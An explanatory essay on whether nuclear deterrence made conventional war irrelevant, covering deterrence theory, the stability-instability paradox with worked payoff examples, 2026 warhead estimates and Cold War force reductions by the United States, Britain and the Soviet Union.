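# Nuclear deterrence and the persistence of conventional war

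## What does it mean to say nuclear weapons made conventional war irrelevant?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening, explicitly or implicitly, to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It became central to the great powers' defence policies in the years after August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The idea that nuclear weapons made conventional war irrelevant developed alongside it. The reasoning is that if a handful of bombs can ruin a country in a day, no sane government will start a war with a country that has them, and conventional forces have lost their purpose. Conventional forces are armies, navies, air forces, missiles and drones that do not use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

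Conventional war has continued, and nuclear-armed states have done much of the fighting. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, the political scientist Stephen Walt counted at least five significant wars that the United States alone had fought since 1945, besides many minor ones. Whether this refutes the claim that nuclear weapons made conventional war irrelevant depends on what the claim meant.

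### How deterrence works

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, strictly distinguished two ways a state can discourage an attacker. It can build defences so strong that an attack would plainly fail, or it can threaten to hurt the attacker so badly afterwards that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile. Waltz used "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment, but many writers now call the two methods deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Nuclear weapons work mostly by punishment, although Waltz thought small warheads might also serve as a battlefield defence. They give a state a reason not to launch a drone across a border, provided it believes the other side might really use them, but they do not physically stop the drone.

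The threat is also worthless if the attacker can destroy the weapons before anyone launches them. Deterrence therefore requires second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an enemy's first blow and still retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) illustrates how hard this is to achieve. A commentator had supposed that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that, even with the bombers at ten separate sites and in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. Retaliation also requires a force that can run safely and affordably in peacetime, someone able to decide on retaliation and get the order through, and weapons that can reach enemy territory, get past its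 air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Waltz thought fears that a first strike could destroy a small nuclear arsenal were exaggerated. He argued that an attacker would need to know how many warheads the victim had, where every one of them was, and that none would be moved or fired before the strike hit. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command could promise to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but not all of them, and any that survived could be used to retaliate. On this view, a small state might deter an attack with ten real weapons and ten dummies.

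Two rivals are in a state of mutual assured destruction when each has a second-strike capability large enough to ruin the other, so neither can save itself by striking first.

Strategists call the point at which a state would use nuclear weapons the nuclear threshold. Most governments deliberately leave it unclear so that opponents have to stay well away from it. China is an exception on paper, because it has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia revised its published doctrine in November 2024 and appeared to widen the range of situations in which it might use nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces*, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda's (2026) chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

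Nine states have nuclear weapons. The chapter gives these estimates for January 2026:

| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
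| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are mounted on missiles or kept at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still bring into use, and the last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The figures are least certain for the smaller arsenals. Israel does not acknowledge having one, and the numbers of deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are little more than informed guesses. Since February 2026, when the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired, outsiders have also lost the official data that the two countries used to exchange.

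### Where the claim comes from

Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, a chapter of the Yale volume *The Absolute Weapon*, reported that the atomic bomb had already led many intelligent people to doubt whether military policy still mattered. Brodie himself argued that an aggressor who feared retaliation would know that even the winner would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, so no victory could be worth the damage. He thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. The chief purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" and that it could have almost no other purpose.

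In the rest of the chapter, Brodie was more cautious about dismissing conventional forces than that passage suggests on its own. He denied that the bomb made war impossible. He wanted a protected force for retaliation, a small professional force to carry out invasions, and a very large force, built on trained reserves, to resist them. He did think the navy's power had become largely redundant at the moment of its greatest glory. He also considered a major war in which both sides had the bomb and neither used it, but thought it improbable, because he could not easily see why a fear of retaliation strong enough to keep the bombs in storage would be too weak to prevent the war itself.

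By the late 1950s, many people were much more confident than Brodie that all-out war was nearly obsolete. Wohlstetter described this belief as perhaps the prevalent one, held by Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron, George Kennan and many others, and wrote his essay to contest it. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had even asked how little effort it would now take to keep global war abolished.

Waltz made the fullest argument for optimism. He argued that governments have often gambled on conventional wars because defeat, if it came, would be distant and the damage limited. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win although they thought their forces evenly matched, and in 1941 Japan could hope to defeat the United States only if several unlikely things happened. A government considering war against a nuclear-armed country is unsure whether its own country will survive, and it can see that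 danger without a precise estimate of the military balance. The more its attack threatens the other side, the more likely nuclear retaliation becomes, so it can safely pursue only small gains, which are seldom worth a war. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might do more good than harm.

This argument is easy to overstate. Waltz wrote that war between nuclear-armed states "remains possible", although victory had become too dangerous. The argument applies to wars that could threaten one side's survival, and it does not rule out shelling across a border between two nuclear-armed neighbours.

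### The case that deterrence is failing

The opposite view has gained ground with the wars of the 2020s. Its most prominent recent statement is Rose Gottemoeller's 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, wrote that "nuclear deterrence is not working". Her evidence is a series of attacks on nuclear powers, none of which brought a nuclear response. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used smuggled drones to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis then fired missiles at Israel, and in March 2026 Iran aimed at the Israeli reactor at Dimona. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, struck deep into each other's territory in May 2025.

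Gottemoeller argued that as long as governments are unwilling to use their nuclear weapons, an arsenal does little against salvos of cheap drones, and that the money would be better spent on air defence and on protecting the nuclear forces themselves. She was answering the popular view, drawn from the same wars, that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine and that Israel and the United States would not have bombed a nuclear-armed Iran. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, expressed a similar doubt in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), saying that the fighting between India and Pakistan challenged the logic of deterrence.

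But Gottemoeller also conceded that the traditional theory still holds between Russia and NATO, which have avoided a direct clash throughout the war in Ukraine. In South Asia, the fear of nuclear use brought in outside mediators and helped end the fighting quickly. She wanted existing nuclear powers to keep their weapons to deter other nuclear powers.

Gottemoeller and Waltz disagree less than her title suggests. Waltz was mainly asking whether two nuclear-armed states would fight a war for high stakes. Most of Gottemoeller's examples are attacks by states or groups without nuclear weapons, and a drone raid on an air base does not threaten Russia's survival. Both arguments apply only to India and Pakistan, and even there Waltz's theory allows for a short fight over limited stakes. Her examples do weaken the broader belief that nuclear weapons protect their owner against attack in general.

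### Four claims

The claim that nuclear weapons made conventional war irrelevant is therefore best split into four claims. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and different evidence counts against each.

1. *Nuclear-armed states do not fight each other.* Any deliberate combat between the forces of two such states contradicts this as it stands, and the clashes of May 2025 already do. Waltz's narrower version would fail only if one nuclear-armed state fought another for something close to survival, such as its capital or a large part of its territory. The distinction matters because some theorists expect small wars to become easier precisely where large ones have become unthinkable, a proposition known as the stability-instability paradox.

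2. *Nobody attacks a nuclear-armed state.* The test is a deliberate attack on such a state's territory or forces, and it makes no difference whether the attacker is a government or an armed group. Gottemoeller's cases belong here. As with claim 1, a weaker version is worth keeping in view, that nobody tries to conquer a nuclear-armed state or destroy its government. A raid leaves that version standing; an invasion aimed at the capital would not.

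3. *A nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces.* Walt summarised the theory behind this: a state with a secure second-strike force can protect its independence by threatening punishment instead of defending its borders. Waltz listed the hope of escaping a ruinous conventional arms race among the reasons why countries want the bomb. High military spending by nuclear powers is only weak evidence against the claim, since governments buy weapons out of habit and for wars of choice. It would be more telling if a government had cut its conventional forces, trusted to its nuclear ones, and then found itself with no usable answer to an attack or had to rebuild what it had cut.

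4. *Nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat.* This concerns compellence, the use of a threat to make an opponent change course or give something up, whereas deterrence only asks the opponent to refrain from acting. Nuclear threats that the target defied at no cost would count against it, and so would a finding that nuclear-armed states do no better in such confrontations than other states. Believers in deterrence have no need of this claim. Waltz rejected most of it, arguing that nuclear blackmail is credible only from a state with a nuclear monopoly or one that has already committed troops and taken losses. Brodie was more worried and thought that horror of the bomb might help a ruthless government to the kind of bloodless gains that Hitler had made in the 1930s.

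### What the absence of war can show

People in this debate often conflate two facts about the period since 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the great powers have not fought a general war. These are separate facts and may have different causes. Christopher Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a failure of deterrence and, in the same passage, counted it a success that nuclear weapons remained unused. Gottemoeller's argument implies that avoiding nuclear use can even make conventional war harder to prevent. If leaders feel a strong taboo against firing a nuclear weapon, and everyone knows it, an opponent with conventional weapons has less to fear.

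The long peace among the great powers also has rival explanations. Waltz himself attributed only half of it to nuclear weapons and the other half to bipolarity, the division of the world between two superpowers that each knew which rival to watch. The peace continued after the Soviet collapse ended bipolarity in 1991, which is some evidence for the nuclear explanation, though for years afterwards no other power was strong enough to challenge the United States.

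A harder problem is that successful deterrence leaves no event to observe. Iranian missiles landing in Israel were filmed, but an attack that a general staff considered and dropped leaves a memorandum at most, and perhaps nobody ever considered one. A list of attacks on nuclear powers can therefore refute the claim that such attacks never happen, but it cannot show how many more there would have been without the weapons. Nor does a quiet border show that deterrence worked if neither side wanted anything across it. A related asymmetry affects the long-running dispute between Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who expected accidents and misjudgements as nuclear weapons spread. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observed that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

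The most useful cases are those where a government had the motive and means to strike but stopped at a recognisable limit. Russia has had a strong motive to cut off the weapons that NATO countries send to Ukraine. It attacks the shipments once they cross the Ukrainian border but, as Gottemoeller noted, has avoided striking NATO territory.

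## Why might two nuclear-armed states fight a conventional war?

Most explanations of why two nuclear-armed states might still fight each other begin with the credibility problem. Suppose one such state seizes a few border hilltops from another, and each has a second-strike capability. The victim can threaten nuclear retaliation, but carrying out the threat would almost certainly lead to the destruction of some of its own cities, which are worth far more to it than the hilltops. The attacker knows this and has little reason to believe the threat.

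Peter Schram (2025) argues in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent that can strike back unless its own existence were at stake. Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point after the India-Pakistan ceasefire of May 2025, argued that nuclear threats protect a state's survival and most vital interests, but that two rivals can fight with conventional weapons over anything less. To do so, each must know where the other draws the line, which is hard when the nuclear threshold is unclear.

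If this reasoning is right, we would expect nuclear-armed states to sometimes fight each other over small stakes, but not over large ones.

### Snyder's argument

American strategists faced the credibility problem in Europe, where the United States practised extended deterrence, promising to protect its allies with its own nuclear arsenal. NATO seemed outnumbered. According to S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), in 1955 it had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 on its own western territory. Later analysts disputed the size of the Soviet advantage. Washington therefore threatened to answer an invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear attack on the United States, keeping that promise meant risking American cities to protect West German ones.

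The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart remarked in 1954 that the more the hydrogen bomb reduced the likelihood of full-scale war, the more it increased the possibility of "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression", as quoted in Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. In a limited war, the parties restrict their aims, the area of fighting, their targets or their weapons.

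The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its best-known form in a 1965 essay. Masahiro Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, broke the argument into steps. When each side can destroy the other's society, using strategic nuclear weapons for anything except answering a nuclear attack is suicidal. The two arsenals therefore deter very little besides each other's use. Below the nuclear level, the rivals are in nearly the same position as states without nuclear weapons, so the one with the stronger army is free to use it. Snyder concluded that if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war". He said the same about the limited use of nuclear weapons, so he was not claiming that such a war would stay conventional.

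In this argument, "stability" means only strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The concept was meant to address a danger of the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack and prepared to strike first, which made the other more nervous. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected late in the Cold War that the concept treated misunderstanding as the main cause of war and neglected the problem of protecting allies. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had done much to develop it, asked in 2013 whether strategic stability was "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing".

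### A worked example

A simple example illustrates Snyder's argument. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each now holds half of it. The winner of a conventional war would take the whole prize, and State 1, which has the stronger army, would win with probability 0.7. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to State 1 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to State 2. State 1 would gain by fighting because its current share is worth only 0.5.

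The states can launch nuclear strikes only after a conventional war has begun, and they decide simultaneously whether to do so. Let b₁ be the probability that State 1 wins the nuclear war if it strikes first, and b₂ the same for State 2. These probabilities depend mainly on how much of the enemy's arsenal a first strike would destroy. Nuclear losses are on a scale of 10, twenty times what each state holds under the status quo. A state that strikes first with a winning probability of b gets a payoff of b − 10(1 − b). Its losses fall as b rises because destroying more enemy weapons reduces retaliation. The state it attacks gets (1 − b) − 10b.

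If both states have fairly secure arsenals, with b₁ = b₂ = 0.55, a nuclear first strike has a payoff of 0.55 − (10 × 0.45) = −3.95 for either side. Neither state strikes first, and State 1 starts a conventional war for a payoff of 0.6.

Now suppose that State 2's weapons are easy to destroy, so that b₁ = 0.98. Striking first is worth 0.98 − (10 × 0.02) = 0.78 to State 1, which is more than it would get from a conventional war. State 2 expects this strike and would get −9.78 if it waited, so it will also launch as soon as the war begins. State 1 would get 0.78 only by firing alone, so it cannot count on that payoff. If a simultaneous exchange is worse for both states than the status quo but better than being hit first, which is a reasonable assumption, State 1 does not start the war.

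| | Both arsenals secure (b₁ = b₂ = 0.55) | State 2 vulnerable (b₁ = 0.98, b₂ = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 keeps the status quo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State 1 fights a war that stays conventional | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| State 1 strikes first | −3.95 | 0.78 |
| State 2 fights a war that stays conventional | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 strikes first | −3.95 | −3.95 |
| State 2 waits while State 1 strikes | −5.05 | −9.78 |
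| Result | Conventional war | Status quo holds |

The safer pair of arsenals is thus the one that leads to war. State 1 becomes tempted to strike first when b₁ passes about 0.964. State 2 would be tempted earlier, at about 0.927, because it expects to do badly in a conventional war and so gives up less by abandoning it. A nuclear advantage is therefore more likely to turn a war nuclear when the side with the weaker army holds it.

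The example also shows two limits of Snyder's argument. First, secure arsenals do not create a reason to fight. If a conventional war cost State 1 more than 0.2, it would keep the status quo however safe the nuclear balance was. Second, Snyder's result follows only if both governments trust a conventional war to stay conventional. Even with b₁ and b₂ at 0.55, a state that expected its opponent to launch would rather launch at the same time than be hit first. If both states expected the other to launch, any war would go nuclear, so neither would start one.

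### Losing control on purpose

In 1984 the American political scientist Robert Jervis summarised the stability-instability paradox, the argument that secure nuclear arsenals make conventional war more likely. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) notes that Jervis ultimately doubted this, because a challenger could never be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

Thomas Schelling explained how a government can use uncertainty about escalation to threaten an opponent, even when it cannot credibly say it will start a nuclear war. It can send troops into a disputed city or keep fighting after a first clash, and each step adds to a danger of nuclear war that neither side fully controls. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The opponent only has to believe that the fighting might escalate to nuclear war, even if it doubts that anyone would choose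 mutual destruction.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that much of the value of NATO's forces did not depend on whether they could stop a Soviet invasion. He saw a main consequence of limited war, and potentially a main purpose of fighting one, as being "to raise the risk of larger war". Even an army too small to win could deter an attack, because attacking it would start a war that nobody could be sure of stopping.

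Kapur described how the United States acted on this logic in Europe. American ground troops were partly a tripwire, meant to ensure that any invasion involved the United States at once. The United States placed tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, where an advancing army would either overrun them or provoke their use. It also planned limited nuclear strikes that would spare most Soviet targets, and it built weapons for counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or reduce retaliation. In the worked example, counterforce weapons raise b₁. All these measures made a Soviet conventional attack more likely to end in nuclear war, and so less attractive.

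The Soviet Union never attacked. Kapur took this as a sign that the American measures had worked, so the peace did not refute Snyder. But Kapur did not definitely claim that Soviet leaders had ever wanted to invade. Cold War Europe is therefore weak evidence for or against the paradox, even though strategists developed the paradox for that case.

### How a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident

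Schelling's threat works only if a conventional war could really turn nuclear without anyone deciding that it should. Schram described several ways this could happen.

Warning systems can fail, and a false alarm that officers would dismiss in peacetime looks much more plausible when missiles are already flying. Soldiers can also exceed their orders, and a faulty navigation system or a misread map can put a unit where it makes a limited operation look like the start of an invasion. These errors are more dangerous where a government has given local commanders some authority over nuclear weapons or has automated part of the decision to launch.

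A conventional war can also escalate without anyone making a mistake. Air forces usually try to destroy enemy radars, headquarters and communications early in a war to make later operations easier. If the same radars and communications also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, these strikes weaken its second-strike capability, whether or not the attacker intends this. The enemy cannot easily tell whether the strikes are meant to win the air war or to begin a disarming nuclear attack. If it believes it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, it may take drastic steps to preserve that ability, including attacking the weapons that threaten it. The political scientist Barry Posen did much of the work on this problem, which he called inadvertent escalation. In the worked example, conventional bombing would raise b during the war.

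New nuclear rivals probably run the greatest risk. Krepon argued that in the early years the two governments may have no reliable way to talk, and that neither knows much about the size or location of the other's arsenal, which encourages both to assume the worst in a crisis. Their weapons are also less likely to survive a first strike.

None of these routes has yet led to nuclear use. That is some reassurance about short border clashes, but much less about a long, intense war between two nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one.

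### Why the conventional balance still matters

In the usual theory of brinkmanship, the side more willing to run risks wins, and the size of its army hardly matters. Waltz eventually agreed. In a later version of his debate with Scott Sagan, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he wrote that with nuclear weapons "small conventional forces are equivalent to large conventional forces", because nobody can use the large ones against a nuclear power. If he is right, claim 3, that a nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces, would follow almost directly.

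In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Robert Powell pointed out that the irrelevance of armies was largely an assumption of the standard models. He replaced that assumption with a trade-off. A nuclear-armed challenger chooses how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force improves its chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes the war less likely to stay limited. The defender then decides whether to resist in ways that raise the risk of escalation further.

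Suppose, for illustration, that a challenger values the prize at 1 and nuclear war at −10. A small operation has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. A large one has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk. The large operation would be better if there were no risk of nuclear war. Once that risk is included, the small operation is worth (0.99 × 0.5) − (0.01 × 10), or about 0.4, and the large one (0.95 × 0.8) − (0.05 × 10), or 0.26. The challenger therefore chooses the small operation and holds back most of its army to limit the risk of nuclear war.

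A defender must make the same calculation when deciding how hard to hit back. Without nuclear weapons, a weak state that raided a strong neighbour could expect the neighbour's whole army in reply. If both states have nuclear weapons, a large reply may be so dangerous that the neighbour settles for a small one, which makes the raid worth trying. Powell's example was Pakistan and India. As Bailo and Goldsmith explained, Powell saw this as a reason for weak states to acquire nuclear weapons, which can turn a contest of strength into one of resolve, meaning willingness to run risks over the issue at stake.

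In Powell's model, military strength still matters because the likely outcome of the conventional fighting affects the risk of nuclear escalation. A state facing a crushing defeat may feel it has nothing left to lose by escalating. Resolve affects the fighting too, since the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved of the two. Powell also found that when the nuclear balance is less stable, meaning that using more force raises the nuclear risk more sharply, intense conventional war is less likely and minor fighting is more likely.

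The kind of conventional force a state has may matter as much as the quantity. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional threats in a crisis, a government needs, among other things, a limited option that can achieve its military purpose without reaching the level of escalation the government wants to avoid. An army fit only for all-out invasion would not provide such an option.

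### Does more force always mean more risk?

Schram questioned Powell's assumption that using more force always raises the risk of nuclear war. Most of the ways a war could turn nuclear by accident take time to develop, so they are less likely in a short war. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer than unequal ones. A state might therefore reduce the nuclear risk by sending enough troops to end the war quickly.

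In Schram's model, a conventional war between evenly matched sides lasts longest on average and is the most likely to end in a nuclear exchange. If p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)) and in a nuclear exchange at a rate of n. The conventional rate is lowest when p is one half. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates. With illustrative values α = 0.1 and n = 0.01, that probability is about 2.4 per cent when the sides are equal and 0.9 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

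The model also gives a more complicated answer than Waltz's to the question of how large an army a nuclear power needs. To deter a challenge, the defender must be strong enough to meet two conditions:

- It must itself be willing to fight, which requires p to be at least 1 − αv/(c + nN).
- The challenger must prefer not to fight, which requires p to be at least αv/(c + nN).

Here v is the value of the prize, c the running cost of conventional fighting and N the loss in a nuclear war, each measured for the state whose willingness to fight is being assessed. Nuclear danger makes the challenger easier to deter, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight, so the defender needs better odds before its resistance is believable. The defender must have enough force both to deter the challenger and to make its own resistance believable, so the larger of these two requirements determines how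 much it needs.

Suppose that α is 0.1, c is 0.2 and N is 10 for both states, and that the nuclear danger n rises from zero to 0.01. If both value the prize at 1.5, the chance of winning that the defender needs falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If both value it at only 0.8, that chance rises from 0.6 to 0.73. Schram's example of a valuable prize is West Germany, where nuclear danger probably let NATO manage with a smaller army than it otherwise would have needed. The examples of less valuable prizes are the Cold War disputes in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where the same danger could make American resistance less believable unless the United States committed more troops. Schram suggested that this may be one reason why the United States did not use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, because they might have raised the risk beyond what Americans would accept for that war. This is a difficulty for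 claim 3, since a nuclear power may need more conventional force in the disputes where its nuclear threats are least credible.

Schram found that nuclear danger makes war less frequent overall. But some wars are avoided because the defender gives way, so peace at a border can also mean that one state has seized territory without a fight.

The evidence for the claim about short wars is thinner. Schram's main case is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops crushed the revolution in about eight days despite the possibility of Western intervention. Schram argues that overwhelming force prevented a long conflict that the West could have joined. However, the Soviet leadership had good reasons to end the revolt quickly with or without nuclear weapons, so the case fits the model but is weak evidence for it.

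The theory also has a gap. A sudden, massive offensive may be short, but it is also the most likely to hit command posts and make the victim fear for its nuclear forces. Schram left that possibility for later research. Powell's assumption seems better suited to an attack that threatens the enemy's survival or its arsenal, and Schram's to an overwhelming operation confined to a small area. Neither model shows how a government could tell in advance which effect would be stronger.

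### Two readings of the paradox

Scholars often cite the stability-instability paradox to explain fighting between nuclear-armed states, but they use the term for two opposite mechanisms. Kapur found both in the literature on South Asia. Waltz held that states can fight at low levels because fighting at high levels is impossible, while Sumit Ganguly attributed the region's violence to the fear of nuclear escalation.

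One explanation, Snyder's, is that conventional fighting is safe because the two nuclear arsenals cancel out and make escalation very unlikely. On this view, the state with the better army is free to use it. The argument fits the Western fear of a Soviet invasion, since the supposed attacker also had the stronger army.

One explanation is that the danger of nuclear escalation can make fighting useful to the weaker state. A small attack will probably not bring a nuclear reply, but a full-scale conventional war might. The weaker state can therefore attack on a small scale and rely on the stronger state's fear of escalation to protect it from a full-scale response. The danger also alarms other governments, which may mediate, and the weaker state may get better terms through them than it could have won by itself. Kapur applied this account to Pakistan, and Powell's model works in much the same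 way.

| | Fighting is safe | Fighting is useful because it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a growing war goes nuclear | Very low | Substantial |
| Likely attacker | A dissatisfied state with the stronger army | A dissatisfied state with the weaker army |
| Likely response | Vigorous conventional defence | Restraint by the stronger side |
| Effect of a lower risk of escalation on small attacks | More of them | Fewer of them |

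Both readings predict that large conventional wars will become less likely as the risk of escalation rises, but they disagree about small ones. Kapur argued that the second reading has a limit, because nobody would risk even a border raid if it were likely to bring immediate nuclear use. Small attacks should therefore be most common when the risk of escalation is moderate.

Snyder's and Kapur's explanations are easiest to test by checking which side attacks in clashes between nuclear powers. Attacks mostly by the stronger side would favour Snyder, while attacks mostly by the weaker side, such as Pakistan's at Kargil in 1999, would favour Kapur. Krepon observed that China and the Soviet Union, and later India and Pakistan, fought border clashes soon after both members of each pair had shown that they had nuclear weapons. Each pair's arsenals were then at their least secure, so this timing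 is some evidence against the idea that safety causes the fighting. It is not decisive, because both pairs had older quarrels that could have led to violence anyway.

Kapur and Kurita disagree partly because they define strategic stability differently. Kapur defined it as a low probability that a conventional war will turn nuclear. Kurita used the more common definition, under which neither side has a reason to strike first or to expand its arsenal. Two states can be stable in Kurita's sense, with weapons that no first strike could eliminate, and still face a serious risk that a large conventional war would get out of control. Kurita therefore argued that stable arsenals can embolden a conventionally weaker state, which sounds like the opposite of Kapur's conclusion but is compatible with it.

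The difference also matters for policy. If states fight small wars because nuclear escalation is unlikely, measures that reduce the risk of escalation may lead to more fighting along the border. But if the risk of escalation protects a weaker state that starts such a war, the same measures would expose it to its neighbour's full conventional strength and give it a reason to stop. Kurita, however, expected each rival to look for new options for the limited use of force, and the risk of nuclear use to rise as they found them.

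## Have nuclear powers been able to do without large conventional forces?

The United States (from 1953), Britain (from 1957) and the Soviet Union (in 1960) cut their forces in the belief that nuclear weapons could replace troops, long before anyone modelled how many soldiers a nuclear power needs. If claim 3 is right that a nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces, those cuts should have lasted.

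### The American monopoly

The United States dismantled most of its wartime military while it was the only nuclear power, a period that ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. US forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to 1.6 million two years later, and defence spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal 1945 to about $9 billion in fiscal 1948.

The United States demobilized after the Second World War mainly because soldiers and their families wanted the war to be over and Congress wanted lower spending. The bomb had little to do with it, as there was hardly an arsenal to rely on. The country had 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and specialists needed days to assemble one.

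The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. President Harry Truman had no army nearby that could have forced the roads open against serious resistance. In July he sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but none of them had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. American and British crews kept the city supplied by air, delivering about 2.3 million tons in all, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

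So the monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, and he kept it up for ten months after the bombers arrived. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, perhaps because Stalin feared war with the only nuclear power, although he had plenty of other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The United States gained little from the bomb elsewhere either. The Soviet army stayed in eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. This is evidence against claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat, in conditions that should have favoured the claim. The test is imperfect, because Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat over Berlin.

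American confidence in a small army ended in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea and Truman needed ground troops within days. The US Army then had 593,000 soldiers. Defence spending rose from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950 to $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953, and the armed forces grew from 1.46 million people to about 3.6 million. The Korean War accounted for only part of this growth. Officials had already concluded from the Soviet atomic test of 1949 that the American nuclear arsenal would soon deter much less, and in 1951 Truman sent four more divisions to Europe.

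### Three attempts to replace soldiers

| | Before the cut | Low point or target | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all services | 3.56 million (1953) | 2.48 million (1961) | 2.81 million (1962) |
| United States, Army only | 1.53 million (1953) | 0.86 million (1961) | 1.07 million (1962) |
| Britain, all services | 690,000 (1957) | 375,000 (target for the end of 1962) | Conscription never returned |
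| Soviet Union, all services | 3.62 million (January 1960) | 2.42 million (target, within two years) | Cut halted in July 1961 at about 3 million |

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 convinced that the country could not afford Truman's rearmament indefinitely. He expected the rivalry with the Soviet Union to last for decades and thought that military spending at that level would eventually damage the economy it was supposed to protect. His policy, the New Look, relied more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. In October 1953 he approved a directive under which the armed forces were to consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. In January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would stop trying to match every local attack with local forces and would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate by means and at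 places of its own choosing. This policy became known as massive retaliation.

Under Eisenhower's New Look, the Army shrank by more than two-fifths by 1961, while the nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to more than 22,000. Defence spending fell to $42.5 billion in fiscal 1956 and then rose to $49.6 billion in fiscal 1961, but because the economy was growing, its share of national output fell from about 14 per cent to 9. The policy did produce savings, but it never came close to doing without an army. At their smallest, Eisenhower's armed forces were still about 70 per cent larger than Truman's had been in June 1950.

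Massive retaliation also suffered from the credibility problem, since it threatened nuclear war over disputes that were not worth one. Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff until 1959, complained that it left a president to choose between general nuclear war and retreat. Eisenhower himself did not rely on it for small crises. When Lebanon's government asked for help in July 1958, he sent about 14,000 troops.

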